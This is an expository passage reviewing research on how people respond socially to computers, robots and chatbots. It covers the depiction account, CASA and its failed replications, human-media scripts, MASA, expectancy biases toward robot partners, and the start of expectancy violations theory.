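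Clark and Fischer think that people deal with social robots as they deal with puppets. They imagine a character and respond to it, while keeping track of the object that produces it. People can talk to a puppet, whereas they can only look at a statue such as Michelangelo's David. In a 1964 television appearance, the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen's dummy, Charlie McCarthy, asked Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing. She answered Charlie, "Great idea!", though she knew that her father was doing the talking.

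In both explanations, the user knows the robot is a machine. A mindless user ignores this knowledge while responding, whereas someone who is playing along uses it. If Clark and Fischer are right, people should be able to stop pretending at any moment, and some should choose not to pretend at all.

Clark and Fischer describe both kinds of behaviour. A robot called Smooth brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them, whom they call Beth, said "Cheers" and raised her glass, although the robot had no arms and could not do the same. She then spoke Danish to her companions in front of it, which would have been rude to an English-speaking guest. The other two never answered the robot.

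People also differ in whether they exchange greetings with a robot. When the robot dog Aibo asked participants how they were, one laughed and said "I'm good, and you?", while another paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. About half the visitors who typed messages to a robot receptionist in a university building began with a greeting, and those who did were also more polite in the rest of the exchange. In another study, 97% of 90 children and teenagers returned a robot's greeting and handshake. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% of people returned a greeting from the robot Smooth, and 40% of participants in a laboratory returned one from a robotic wheelchair.

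Clark and Fischer argue that a response can't be automatic if people vary in their willingness to give it. But blushing is automatic, and some people blush far more than others. The greeting rates also come from different robots, ages and places, so the differences may not reflect willingness. Beth's behaviour is stronger evidence, because the person and the robot stayed the same. A defender of mindlessness can still explain it, because "Cheers!" is a strong cue for "Cheers", and once the robot had stopped talking, nothing was left to trigger a reply.

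Clark and Fischer accept that part of the process is automatic. For example, a fluent speaker can't help understanding a robot's words. In *Taking a Strong Interactional Stance*, a commentary published with the article, Förster, Broz and Neerincx (2023) argue that automatic and semi-automatic processes shape how people talk to robots more than Clark and Fischer allow. They also doubt that people see a robot as a depiction of some other character, because robots have become a category of their own in people's minds.

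Emotions raise a different problem. In one experiment, people who watched a video of someone choking and hitting a small dinosaur robot were more aroused, and later reported more pity for it, than people who watched someone stroking it. Clark and Fischer compare this to sadness at a film, which people feel about the character and not the actress. But Blatter and Weber-Guskar (2023), in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots*, point out that some people's feelings about robots can move them to act, while feelings about fiction usually can't. For example, someone horrified by a murder in *Hamlet* does not call an ambulance. They think the depiction account can be adapted to explain this difference, but it does not predict it.

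Other commentators think existing theories can already explain this behaviour. Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson (2023), in *Trait attribution explains human–robot interactions*, note that people also differ in how much humanity they attribute to pets, fictional characters and members of other groups, and that these attributions can change during an encounter. Beth might simply have found the robot more humanlike when it spoke than when it was silent. They concede that trait attribution does not explain why people sometimes seem to switch knowingly. *Who's there?* makes nearly the opposite objection, that depiction is everywhere and so would not set machines apart. People also depict social roles to one another, as when a waiter acts the part of a waiter.

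The comparison with puppets may also be too simple. A puppeteer supplies Kermit's words, but the technology that moves a social robot's body also determines what the character can say and do. Carroll (2023) argues in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy* that such robots merge character and prop, which can both delight and confuse people.

It is hard to see how an experiment could decide the matter. Bartneck (2023) complains in *The Dorian Gray Refutation* that Clark and Fischer use many concepts without specifying how they relate, and that no experiment has shown their account to predict behaviour better than the media equation. Asking people whether they are pretending may not help, since Rueben (2023) suspects in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that they often can't tell. If so, Clark and Fischer can answer the objection that the Stanford participants never mentioned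 make-believe, but they also lose the most obvious evidence for their account, which is people's own reports of pretending.

The depiction account is most plausible for machines with a name, a body or a personality. It fits the original politeness experiment poorly, because the tutoring computer displayed facts and buttons, and it is unclear what character its users could have imagined.

### Machines that make people think

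Van der Goot and Etzrodt (2023), in *Disentangling two fundamental paradigms in human-machine communication research*, contrast the media equation with what they call media evocation, the view that machines are objects that can prompt people to reflect on ontological categories. They draw on Sherry Turkle, whose collection *Evocative Objects* (2011) is subtitled "Things We Think With". A child who asks whether a talking doll is alive, for example, is using the doll to think about what it means to be alive.

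In media evocation, the user notices that an old rule doesn't fit a new kind of thing and tries to work out what the thing is, whereas a mindless user applies the rule without noticing the poor fit. Someone who notices it may not respond socially at all, but instead come away with a question or a revised idea of what separates people from machines.

Reflection on what a machine is competes with mindlessness as an explanation if people's conclusions affect how they behave. One person might decide that a robot is partly alive, while another decides that the same robot is an appliance. The first person should treat it more considerately if these conclusions guide behaviour, but the conclusions should make no difference if both people are responding mindlessly.

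The study of Robovie, the robot that 97% of the children and teenagers greeted, offers evidence on both sides. The 90 participants, aged 9 to 15, spent fifteen minutes with the robot and then answered 40 questions. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not commit to either answer. One participant said that it was "half living, half not". One would expect this many hesitant answers if the robot made people reconsider their categories.

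But whether children returned Robovie's greeting did not depend much on whether they said it was living. If 97% returned the greeting and 48% said Robovie was not living, at least 45% did both. Shaking hands takes little effort, though, and children in a study may do it because adults are watching. A response that required more effort or some sacrifice might depend more on what they thought the robot was.

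Clark and Fischer explain the hesitation without a new category, by arguing that questions about Robovie are ambiguous because "Robovie" can refer to the machine or to the character. In the same interviews, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. These answers contradict each other if they describe one thing, but not if the character has the feelings and the machine can be sold.

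The interview questions may also have prompted the reflection that participants reported. A teenager who had happily shaken hands with a robot might never have wondered whether it was alive until a researcher asked. Xu and colleagues mention participants who laughed at a robot's humanlike greeting, which is some evidence that they noticed something odd without being asked. But people also laugh when they feel self-conscious about playing along, which is how Clark and Fischer interpret the laughter of the participant who answered Aibo.

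Van der Goot and Etzrodt want studies that record how people classify a machine and use those classifications to help explain people's responses to it. They don't ask researchers to choose between the paradigms. The Stanford researchers recorded the responses but did not treat differences in classification as a possible cause.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of an encounter. Mindless anthropomorphism and a mindless script can work together, since a machine may seem friendly before the user has thought about it, and friendliness is one of the cues that prompt people to say thanks. Playing along can also become habitual. The hotel guest may decide to humour Robin and then say "thanks" by reflex.

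The depiction account also has a role for the programmer, although users thank the character. Clark and Fischer compare social robots to employees who act on someone else's authority. If a robot tutor gives a wrong answer, a pupil may blame the tutor but hold the school or the manufacturer responsible.

Media evocation is compatible with all of these, because people can reflect before or after they respond socially. A guest who thanks Robin out of habit may wonder about it afterwards, and may or may not behave differently at the next screen.

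The main conflict is between two explanations of the same response, mindlessness and conscious belief. A guest who sincerely thinks that Robin enjoys being thanked has considered the signs that Robin is a machine, rather than ignoring them, and has drawn an unusual conclusion. Reminding guests that Robin is software should interrupt a habit but have little effect on someone who already knows this and believes that software can enjoy things.

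## Failed replications and the idea of learned scripts for machines

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports the first direct replication of the politeness experiment, nearly thirty years after the original. A direct replication copies the original procedure instead of testing the same idea on another device.

### Three null results

Heyselaar recruited 132 people, aged 23 on average, through Radboud University in the Netherlands. After the same tutoring session and test as in the original study, 74 of them rated the computer on the machine they had just used, and 58 rated it on an identical machine in the next room.

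| | Same computer asks | Different computer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, original study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Favourability, replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of answers, original study | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of answers, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The original study found two signs of politeness, higher ratings and less varied ones, and the replication found neither. In the replication, the two groups' favourability ratings differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, in the direction opposite to the original effect. Given its sample size, the replication could have missed a true politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, but the original effect was much larger, at around 1.5.

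Heyselaar points out that people now tend to assume that all computers are connected. Participants may have thought that the first computer had access to the answers they entered on the second, and so been polite on both. The figures fit this explanation quite well, since both groups in the replication resemble the polite group in the original. But Dutch students in 2022 may differ from Stanford students in the early 1990s in many ways, and 5.7 may be their honest opinion. A third group that answered on paper would have helped to separate these explanations, because participants would not expect the computer to have access to those answers. The original study had such a group, but Heyselaar left it out because people might answer differently on paper anyway.

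Leichtmann and Nitsch (2021) tried the same idea with robots. Their 107 participants, students with a military background in Munich, each talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot. An operator secretly controlled it from another room. Pepper asked about their favourite colour, for example, and said it wanted to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. The students then rated Pepper's likeability and the quality of the conversation. Pepper asked for the ratings in one group, a different humanoid robot asked in another, and the third group used a tablet.

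Leichtmann and Nitsch expected the highest ratings when the robot Pepper asked about itself, but the data did not support their hypotheses. A public atlas of replications lists the experiment as a failed replication of the 1999 politeness study by Nass and colleagues. Leichtmann and Nitsch had planned the sample to detect a medium to large effect, so they could have missed a small one.

Neither experiment had a person ask for a rating, and perhaps these students would have given a human tutor honest answers too. In that case, the null results would be weak evidence about how people treat computers in particular.

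Sharan, Peter and van Straten (2025) also followed up the teammate experiment in *“Superhuman” Robots in Teams*. In a 2 x 2 design with 260 participants, they varied whether the participant and a social robot depended on each other and whether the robot displayed augmented cognitive abilities. They measured how much participants conformed to the robot, how much they felt they formed a unit with it, and how interactive they found the exchange. Interdependence had no effect on any of these measures, whereas in the 1996 experiment sharing an evaluation with the computer had affected every measure.

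The display of augmented abilities did increase conformity. This may be a social response, like deferring to a clever colleague, but people also trust a calculator over their own arithmetic without treating it socially. Including a human partner with the same apparent abilities would have helped separate these explanations.

In the second experiment of Sharan's dissertation, *How human are our machines?* (2025), people did not return a robot's help even when it had a face. But *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor* reports that, among 72 people who dealt with the robot Pepper, those who had received a favour from it were more likely to buy raffle tickets when it asked. Reciprocity toward robots is therefore an open question, whereas the later tests of politeness and interdependence mostly count against CASA.

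### Scripts learned from machines

Gambino and colleagues proposed revising CASA three years before the desktop replication appeared. They argue that people, machines and how they interact have all changed since the early 1990s. Fewer than 40% of US households owned a computer in 1997, compared with more than 80% in 2016. Machines now give more social cues and can tailor their messages to individual users. People also talk to the same voice assistant for months or years, whereas the Stanford participants used the tutoring computer once.

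People form scripts by repeatedly meeting the same kind of situation. In the early 1990s, nearly everyone's practice at conversation came from other people, so a talking computer could only trigger a script for dealing with humans. Someone who has since used hundreds of automated phone lines may have learned a separate script for machines. Gambino and colleagues call these human-media scripts, and suggest that people apply them as mindlessly as the scripts they use with humans. If so, a person can be blunt to a machine without much thought, just as the Stanford participants supposedly gave little thought to being polite.

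Suppose a pharmacy's automated phone line answers, "Hi there! What can I do for you today?" A caller following a human script says hello, explains that her tablets are running out, and thanks the voice before hanging up. One following a human-media script says "repeat prescription", reads out a number slowly, and hangs up as soon as the voice confirms the order.

The blunt caller might have acted deliberately, because she remembered that nobody was listening, or out of habit. If she has to think in order to be blunt, a toddler pulling at her sleeve should make her slip back into "hello" and "thank you", whereas a habit should survive the distraction. She might even say a curt "repeat prescription" to a human pharmacist who answers in a flat voice. Gambino and colleagues similarly suggest that we may one day treat people like computers.

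Lee's experiment on flattery and distraction comes closest to this test, and it gives the revision little support. People with attention to spare were suspicious of a flattering computer, but people busy with a second task were not. If people had learned a habit of distrusting computer output, it should have persisted despite the second task.

The revision also depends on a doubtful inference. In several long-term studies, people's responses to a machine changed over repeated meetings and then followed a regular pattern. Gambino and colleagues infer that people were mindlessly applying a new script. But deliberate behaviour can be regular too. Someone who reads the forecast every morning and takes an umbrella whenever it predicts rain is predictable, yet thinks about the decision each time. The changes also went in different directions. Trust in a smartphone agent grew over two months in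 one study, while children's social responses to robots faded in another.

### Media as social actors

Lombard and Xu's revision of CASA, the "media are social actors" paradigm (MASA), extends the theory from computers to all media technologies and mainly emphasizes the quality of the cues. Its central concept is a form of social presence in which people perceive the device itself as a social being, whether or not they realize it.

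Lombard and Xu think people evolved to respond to what they call primary cues, such as a face or a human-sounding voice. As evidence, they mention that even 12-month-old infants follow a robot's gaze. They conclude that the quality of cues matters more than the number. A parking meter that speaks in a human voice should therefore seem more social than one with a printed greeting, a beep and a moving arrow.

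People can then respond in two ways. When a machine has many strong cues, like a lifelike android, they attribute human qualities to it mindlessly. When it has few or weak cues and people still treat it socially, they are probably doing so mindfully, like a driver who names a beloved car. Lombard and Xu set this out in nine propositions, which the table summarizes. The last column gives a result that would count against each proposition.

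| Propositions | Content | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Every media technology has some potential to evoke social responses, which depend on cues, user and context together | Hard to imagine |
| 3 and 4 | A single primary cue is enough to make a device seem a social actor, but a secondary cue is not | A human-sounding voice that never has this effect |
| 5 and 6 | More cues and more humanlike cues both strengthen responses, and quality matters more than number | Several weak cues that outdo a strong one |
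| 7 and 8 | People differ in how readily they respond, and may do so mindlessly or mindfully | Responses that are always mindless |
| 9 | Where responses are equally strong, more cues or better ones make the mindless route likelier | Distraction that weakens responses to an android but not to a plain device |

The ninth proposition fits the original politeness experiment badly. A text-only computer has few cues, and they are weak. Unless its interactivity makes up for this, MASA suggests that its users were polite mindfully, which is hard to reconcile with their denials that they were being polite.

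The robot's face did not lead people to return its help, but this does not refute the third proposition, which predicts only that the robot will seem to be a social actor. Lombard and Xu say that this impression need not affect behaviour, so an experimenter who wanted to refute the proposition would have to measure the impression separately.

Lombard and Xu also deny that a study refutes the theory by finding that people do not treat machines like humans. They argue that people treat children, strangers and friends differently, and that all of this is social behaviour. This is reasonable up to a point, since being curt with a stranger is certainly a social act. But they also count typing on a keyboard as a form of interdependence, and find a subtle social element even in the use of a hammer. If using a hammer counts as a social response, it is hard to see what response an experiment could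 find that would not.

### Prediction or hindsight?

Gambino and colleagues published before Heyselaar and Sharan, so they did not invent human-media scripts to explain those particular results. They did know of earlier null results, though, and their revision allows for new ones without predicting them. To predict that people will give a computer honest ratings, a researcher needs to know what the script for rating a computer contains. Perhaps years of pop-ups asking for one to five stars have taught people that a low score offends nobody, which would explain the desktop result. But if Heyselaar had found politeness, a defender of the revision could have said that people had learned to be nice to their devices, or that they were still applying the human script.

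The revision implies that heavy users should treat machines less socially than novices do, because they have had more chance to learn not to. The little evidence available does not clearly support this. Lombard and Xu cite a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues in which people with more computer experience responded more warmly to a computer's flattery, which is the opposite of the effect that would explain the null results.

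A researcher could look for a human-media script by asking people to list, in order, what happens when they call an automated pharmacy line and when they call a human pharmacist. If people share a script for the automated line, their lists for it should resemble each other and differ from their lists for the pharmacist. Their behaviour on a real automated call should also follow their list, and those who have made more such calls should follow it more closely.

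Even this would not show that people apply the script mindlessly. The most convincing evidence of that would be mistakes, such as continuing to give keywords to a machine that understands full sentences and has just prompted them for one.

Nobody seems to have measured a human-media script in this way. Gambino and colleagues say researchers still need to take the first step of finding out what kinds exist, and recommend open-ended methods and studies over time. Gambino and Liu (2022), in *Considering the Context to Build Theory in HCI, HRI, and HMC*, add an account of how people might learn such scripts, but say their claims still need significant empirical work. Some researchers already build on the idea. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, for instance, bases its hypotheses on theory that includes the idea that human-media scripts replace human ones.

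Gambino and Liu's account makes the scripts harder to find. Children learn much about how to treat people by watching others, as when they see what happens to a playground bully. A child who watches a parent type on a phone sees very little of the exchange or its consequences. People must therefore learn to deal with machines mostly from their own experience, often in private, so their scripts may differ from person to person. If everyone has a different script, the theory can't predict what people in general will do. This may be too pessimistic, though, because people can learn the same lesson separately. Callers who use a phone menu that fails to understand long sentences will all learn to use short ones.

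The behaviour Gambino and Liu hope to explain is often unpleasant. In one study, nearly 40% of 59 adolescents made sexualised or dehumanising remarks to a female tutoring agent. Gambino and Liu suggest that the teenagers could have been following a personal script, copying someone they had seen, or feeling less bound by ordinary norms because no other person was present. The remarks alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

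### Other readings of the null results

The simplest alternative is that the original effects were never as strong as they seemed. With ten people in each group, a difference must reach almost one standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, only about one such experiment in ten would detect it, and that experiment would exaggerate it at least threefold. Chance could then explain much of the gap between the original result and Heyselaar's, without any change in people or computers. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole series of positive results from Stanford, unless there were also unpublished failures.

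Some of the later support for CASA is also weaker than it looks. Heyselaar, like Gambino and colleagues, counts a 2018 smartphone experiment by Carolus and colleagues as a success. In the comparison closest to the original experiment, people who answered on the phone they were rating rated it no more favourably than people who answered on another unfamiliar phone. The ratings differed only from those of people who answered on their own phones.

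Heyselaar favors lost novelty as the explanation for the null result, and concludes that CASA may hold only for emerging technology. The Stanford participants used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new. Novelty wears off in other settings too. For example, children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks.

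Novelty is hard to define without looking at the results. Heyselaar treats robots as novel in a 2016 study that found a social response, but as no longer novel in a 2021 study that found none. Most of the students who met Pepper in Munich in 2017 and 2018 were newcomers, and only 5 of the 107 had taken part in a robot experiment before. If novelty were enough to produce a social response, they should have been polite.

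More recent studies also disagree about which machines are still new. *One size fits all?* found that people did not treat robots as they treat humans in a task that measures consideration for others, and suggests that robots may no longer be an emerging technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* considers large language models still emerging, and so expects CASA to apply to them.

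If novelty produces social responses, experienced users should become polite again when they meet an entirely new kind of machine. If they instead apply a script learned from older machines, they should be blunt from the start.

A lack of cues is the weakest explanation for the null results. The computer in Heyselaar's study gave much the same cues as the one in the original, and Pepper had a face, a humanlike body, gestures and speech. A defender of CASA could argue that the threshold has risen, and that text no longer seems social as it did in 1994. But if people's standards rise as they get used to machines, the explanation is learning rather than the "old brain".

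If people really were polite to desktop computers in the 1990s and have since stopped, the old-brain argument is hard to defend, because it allows for no change within a few decades. If the original effect was largely chance, the argument loses some of its evidence but could still be true. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by repeating the experiment with adults who have hardly ever used a computer and seeing whether they are more polite than Heyselaar's students.

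## The expectation that a conversation partner will be human

People use scripts to picture a conversation before it starts. Suppose a new tenant expects the caretaker to show her round the building. She can imagine shaking hands, asking how long he has worked there and grumbling about the lift. If she then learns by email that a robot will give the tour instead, she no longer knows what to picture.

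Spence, Westerman and colleagues (2014) suggest that people bring a *human-to-human interaction script* to first meetings, meaning that they expect and prefer their partner to be a person. This script should produce an *anthropocentric expectancy bias*, a tendency to take a human partner as the standard and so expect less of a machine before any exchange.

The abstracts of the 2014 study and its sequel, *Initial Interaction Expectations with Robots* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2016), use only the first of these terms. *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations* (Lew and Walther, 2022) summarises both studies and refers simply to different expectations for humans and AI. The word "bias" is also a little misleading, because it suggests a mistake. Robots in 2014 were poor at conversation, and someone who expected little of a chat with one was probably right.

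### Why a machine breaks the script

In 2014, people had learned their scripts for conversation almost entirely from other people, so a machine departed from those scripts in a way that a human stranger did not. A tenant meeting a caretaker for the first time knows something about caretakers and a great deal about people. If she meets a robot for the first time, she doesn't know whether it will understand a joke about the lift or wait for her if she stops to tie a shoelace.

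Spence and colleagues predicted from this argument that people who expect a robot partner would be more uncertain about it, expect to like it less, and expect less social presence than people who expect a human partner.

The first prediction fits uncertainty reduction theory, which Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese published in 1975. As Horstmann and Krämer (2019) explain in *Great Expectations?*, the theory holds that when strangers meet, they mainly want to predict and explain each other's behaviour, so they look for information. One shortcut is to put the other person in a social category, such as "caretaker", and assume they have its usual traits. A social robot is hard to categorise because it is an electronic device that looks and acts somewhat alive.

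The theory also includes the axiom that people like someone more as they become less uncertain about them. If this holds for robots, unfamiliarity alone could produce both the first and second results. A study that confirms all three predictions would then provide less independent evidence for the script than it seems to.

But breaking a script doesn't always lower people's expectations. If the email had said that a film star would give the tour, the tenant would be just as unsure what to say, yet she would probably look forward to it. Explaining why people expect to like a robot less therefore takes another premise, such as a preference for human company or a low opinion of robots. The definition of the script includes that preference, but this comes close to assuming what the experiments were meant to show.

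The bias is compatible with CASA because it concerns what people expect before an exchange, while CASA concerns how they behave during one. The tenant may dread the tour and still say "after you" to the robot at the lift door. Both accounts assume that people have scripts for dealing with humans, but they differ in whether people notice that the machine doesn't fit. In an expectation study everyone notices, because the experimenter announces a robot and asks about it before it has given any cue that could trigger a habit. Once the robot starts talking, people may respond to it out of habit.

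The bias is harder to reconcile with the media equation. If people responded to machines as they do to each other, it would be odd for them to expect such different encounters. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, take a middle position, writing that computers and humans may both be social actors without people seeing them as the same type.

### What people expected, and what happened when they talked

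In the 2014 experiment, Spence and colleagues told some people that they would interact with a robot and others that they would interact with another person, then measured the three expectations. The results fitted all three predictions. Nobody had met the partner yet, so the label alone caused the difference, not a flat voice or a clumsy reply. Eun Go, who studied chatbots with S. Shyam Sundar, describes the same effect in a Penn State news report, saying that people "immediately start expecting certain things" once they hear that the partner is a human or a chatbot.

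Edwards and colleagues tested the predictions again in 2016 with 145 students. They measured expectations before and after the students saw whether their partner was a human or a robot. At the second measurement, expected liking averaged 3.55 for the human and 2.80 for the robot. Students also expected less social presence from the robot, with averages of 4.21 for the human and 5.05 for the robot on a scale where higher numbers mean less presence. They were more uncertain about the robot as well.

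The printed effect size for uncertainty is .40, which would mean that the kind of partner accounted for 40% of the variation in students' answers. This must be an error. The share of variation can be calculated from the test statistic t and the degrees of freedom, df, which depend on the number of participants:

t² / (t² + df) = 2.47² / (2.47² + 144) = 6.10 / 150.10 ≈ .04

The kind of partner accounted for about 4% of the variation in students' uncertainty, and the reported figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. An effect of 4% corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. If one student were picked at random from each group, the student expecting a robot would be more uncertain about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the partner made no difference. The effect is real but modest, and many students must have felt surer about the robot than others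 did about the human.

Students also came to expect less social presence from the human partner. The average in the human condition went from 3.63 to 4.21 (higher scores mean less presence), a drop in presence of 0.58 points. If the robot group started from about the same level, its expected presence fell by about 1.42 points. Only 0.84 of that, or about 60%, can be due to the robot. The rest would probably have happened with any partner. One of the study's research questions concerned the change over time in the robot condition, and answering it from that condition alone would mean attributing the whole drop to the robot.

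It isn't clear why the human partner lowered expectations. According to the script argument, the students should have expected a human all along, so seeing one should have changed little. Perhaps an imagined partner is more appealing than a particular stranger, or perhaps people answer more cautiously when asked the same questions a second time.

In a later study, *Initial expectations, interactions, and beyond with social robots* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2019), people had a conversation with a robot, which lowered their uncertainty and raised their sense of social presence. Uncertainty reduction theory predicts that uncertainty will fall when people talk to any stranger, so the fall would show that people had adjusted their expectations to the robot only if the gap between robot and human partners narrowed. The rise in social presence is more interesting because it suggests that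 people had underestimated how socially present the robot would feel. To that extent, it may be accurate to call their initial expectations biased.

Robots don't make people more uncertain about everything, though. Edwards and Edwards showed 231 US adults a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, delivered in the same words by either a graduate assistant or the robot Pepper. Viewers formed a better impression of the human (5.54 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 for the robot), but they were more confident that they knew what the robot "truly" believed (4.95 compared with 4.42).

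This confidence seems surprising, especially since some viewers had learned that the speaker was assigned its position. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may see no gap between what a robot does and what it is like inside, because its programming determines both. The tenant might have no idea how to greet the robot, yet feel sure that it isn't hiding a bad mood. People therefore seem to face at least two kinds of uncertainty about a machine, about how the conversation will go and about what the machine thinks. The script argument covers only uncertainty about how the conversation will go.

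### Robots from films

The script argument treats conversations with people as the source of expectations, but most people who have never spoken to a robot have seen one in a film. Horstmann and Krämer investigated how much this matters. Only 46 of the 433 people in their online survey (about 11%) had ever had contact with a social robot. On average, they remembered nine of the 25 fictional robots on a list that included R2-D2, Wall-E and HAL 9000.

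Horstmann and Krämer combined three kinds of experience in one measure: contact with real robots, news reports or documentaries about them, and knowledge of fictional ones. People with more of this experience credited robots with more skills, and those who credited robots with more skills expected them to play a larger part in daily life. Knowledge of fictional robots contributed most to the measure, and contact with real robots contributed least.

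These high expectations were mostly about machine-like skills, so they conflict less with the anthropocentric bias than they seem to. On a five-point scale, people gave robots an average of 3.56 for machine-like skills and only 1.56 for humanlike ones, such as feeling pain. Horstmann and Krämer also interviewed 13 students and found the same division. Twelve expected robots to help with household chores, while ten said that robots would not replace social contacts.

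This suggests another explanation for the 2014 and 2016 results. People may expect little of a conversation with a robot because they have a stereotype of machines, rather than because the robot departs from a script for humans. Lew and Walther cite Sundar's idea of a "machine heuristic", the common beliefs that AI is precise and objective but also unemotional and cold. Someone who holds these beliefs would expect a dull conversation even if talking to robots were routine.

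The experiments compared a robot only with an ordinary human partner, so they can't rule out the stereotype as the cause of the uncertainty. To separate the two explanations, a study would need a human partner who breaks the script, such as a person who can only answer by pointing at pictures. If breaking the script causes the uncertainty, this partner should cause it too.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't show that films caused the expectations. People who like robots may simply watch more films about them. The questions were also in a fixed order, and Horstmann and Krämer acknowledge that those about film robots could have influenced later answers. People who remembered more fictional robot villains were more inclined to expect robots to turn on humans, but all the kinds of experience together explained only about 5% of the differences in this fear.

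### Preference or inexperience?

People might expect less of machines because they have hardly ever talked to one, or because they would rather talk to a person. Practice should overcome inexperience but might never change a preference. The experiments of 2014 and 2016 can't show which reason applies, because someone who expects to like a robot less may have either.

Horstmann and Krämer separated expectations from preferences in their interviews by asking first what people expected of robots and only then what they would like. The answers were mostly similar, except on empathy. Six of the 13 students wanted a robot that could feel empathy and compassion, but eight expected robots to lack empathy. So people may expect a machine to be a poor companion and still wish it were a better one. Eight students also said they did not want robots to replace or influence their social contacts, and better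 robots would not necessarily change their minds.

Lew and Walther's experiment offers some evidence of a preference for human partners. They varied how relevant the replies in an online shopping chat were to what came before, how fast they arrived, and whether the communicator was labeled human or chatbot. People found communicators most credible when their replies were relevant and quick, whichever label they had. But they consistently found the chatbots less socially attractive. Worse messages can't explain this, because the experiment varied the messages separately from the label. The lower ratings for Pepper's speech are weaker evidence of the same preference, because Pepper and a graduate assistant differ in much more than their label.

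All of these encounters were brief, but Syrdal (2018), in *The Impact of Social Expectation towards Robots on Human-Robot Interactions*, followed people who met robots twice a week for six weeks. Their initial expectations affected how they evaluated the interactions throughout the study, even after a dozen meetings. However, Syrdal compared people who expected different things of a robot, and did not compare robots with human partners. How people came to see the robots socially also depended more on what the interactions had been like than on what they had expected.

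These studies suggest that inexperience explains much of the uncertainty and the low expected presence, both of which improved after one conversation, while a preference for human partners explains more of the gap in liking. This reading is tentative because the studies used different machines and measures. It also appears to conflict with the axiom that people like a partner more as their uncertainty falls. Perhaps the axiom holds for machines, but the gain in liking is too small to make up for their not being human.

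Chatbots ought to make this easier to settle. *Communicating with Machines* (Kim, Etzrodt and colleagues, 2024) describes generative AI as a communicator that people now converse with. Chad Edwards, a co-author, also worked on the original script studies. If people build their scripts from past conversations, and many of those are now with machines, the bias should be weakening, and it should be weaker in the half of US adults who use chatbots than in the half who don't. Repeating the 2016 measurements with both groups would test this, but no such study seems to have appeared by late 2026.

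The nearest recent evidence comes from *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, which adapts to chatbots a study of how people judge whether a listener will notice sarcasm. For example, a reader who knows that a hotel was filthy will see the sarcasm in a message thanking a chatbot for its "wonderful" hotel tip. The reader may assume that the chatbot will see it too, although nobody has told it about the filth. People make this egocentric mistake about human listeners, and the paper reports evidence that they also make it about chatbots.

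If people expected a chatbot to be cold and literal, they should have assumed it would miss the sarcasm. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* similarly argues that conversational AI is easy to use because it draws on familiar routines for asking questions and judging answers. A chatbot may therefore break the script much less than a robot did in 2014. But neither source measured whether people look forward to the conversation, and someone can expect a chatbot to understand sarcasm without wanting to talk to it.

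Expectations have probably changed most in customer service. Many people who open a support chat in 2026 expect software to answer and are surprised when a person does. If uncertainty comes from a departure from the script, these customers should now be more uncertain about a person than about a bot. Most of them may still be relieved to get a person. In that case, people would still prefer a human partner after they had stopped expecting one, and researchers would have to stop treating the preference and the expectation as parts of a single script.

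## What happens when a machine is less humanlike than expected

According to the script argument, people base their expectations of a conversation on human partners. If so, the further a machine falls short of a human partner, the more it should break the human script, and the more uncertain and less socially present the exchange should feel. This prediction is the disruption claim. For example, a robot guide that reads out a list of numbered options should unsettle a visitor more than one that nods and asks the visitor's name, as a person might.

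Testing this claim requires several machines that differ in how humanlike they are. The experiments in which students expected less of a robot than of a person compared only two partners, so they don't test it. The claim would fail if people felt more uncertain with a more humanlike machine than with a less humanlike one, or felt less as if they were with someone.

A machine can be less humanlike than expected in identity, appearance or conversational behaviour. Suppose a student takes Spanish lessons by video. Her tutor falls short in identity if she learns that it is software, even if she would never have guessed. It falls short in appearance if it has a cartoon face, and in behaviour if it asks about her weekend and then ignores the answer. A machine can fall short in one of these ways but not another, since a tutor with a lifelike face may follow the conversation poorly, while a text-only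 tutor may follow it perfectly. Identity is closer to all or nothing, so degrees of falling short apply mainly to appearance and behaviour.

Expectancy violations theory allows for a machine to differ from a human partner in ways that help, while the disruption claim treats every such difference as a loss. For example, a student who is embarrassed by her accent might be relieved to learn that no person is listening, and pleased that her machine tutor never tires of explaining the subjunctive.

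### Expectancy violations theory

Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher at the University of Arizona, developed the theory from research on how close people stand to each other. The usual advice was to keep to the expected distance. Burgoon proposed that some people do better by breaking the rule, and later extended the idea from body language to speech. The theory can be set out in five steps:

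1. *Expectation.* A person predicts how a partner will behave, based on the setting, their relationship and what the partner is like. The expectation is what they think will happen, which may not be what they want.
2. *Departure.* The partner does something noticeably different.
3. *Arousal.* The person becomes more alert and pays more attention to the partner.
4. *Interpretation.* The person works out what the behaviour means. If it is ambiguous, they rely on what they think of the partner. Burgoon calls this the communicator's reward valence, which combines the partner's good and bad qualities with their power to reward or punish.
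5. *Judgement.* The person judges the behaviour good or bad, and does so more strongly than if they had expected it.

Burgoon has revised the third step. According to *Expectancy Violations Theory*, a textbook outline from A First Look at Communication Theory, she replaced arousal with an "orienting response", a kind of mental alertness, and now regards arousal as a side effect. The surprise affects the judgement by drawing attention. In *Transcript of Em Griffin's interview with Judee Burgoon*, she explains that if someone she already likes is even friendlier than she expected, she notices their good qualities more and may find them more persuasive.

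Applied to the Spanish tutor, the theory distinguishes four cases and ranks them.

| | The student expected this | The student did not expect this |
|---|---|---|
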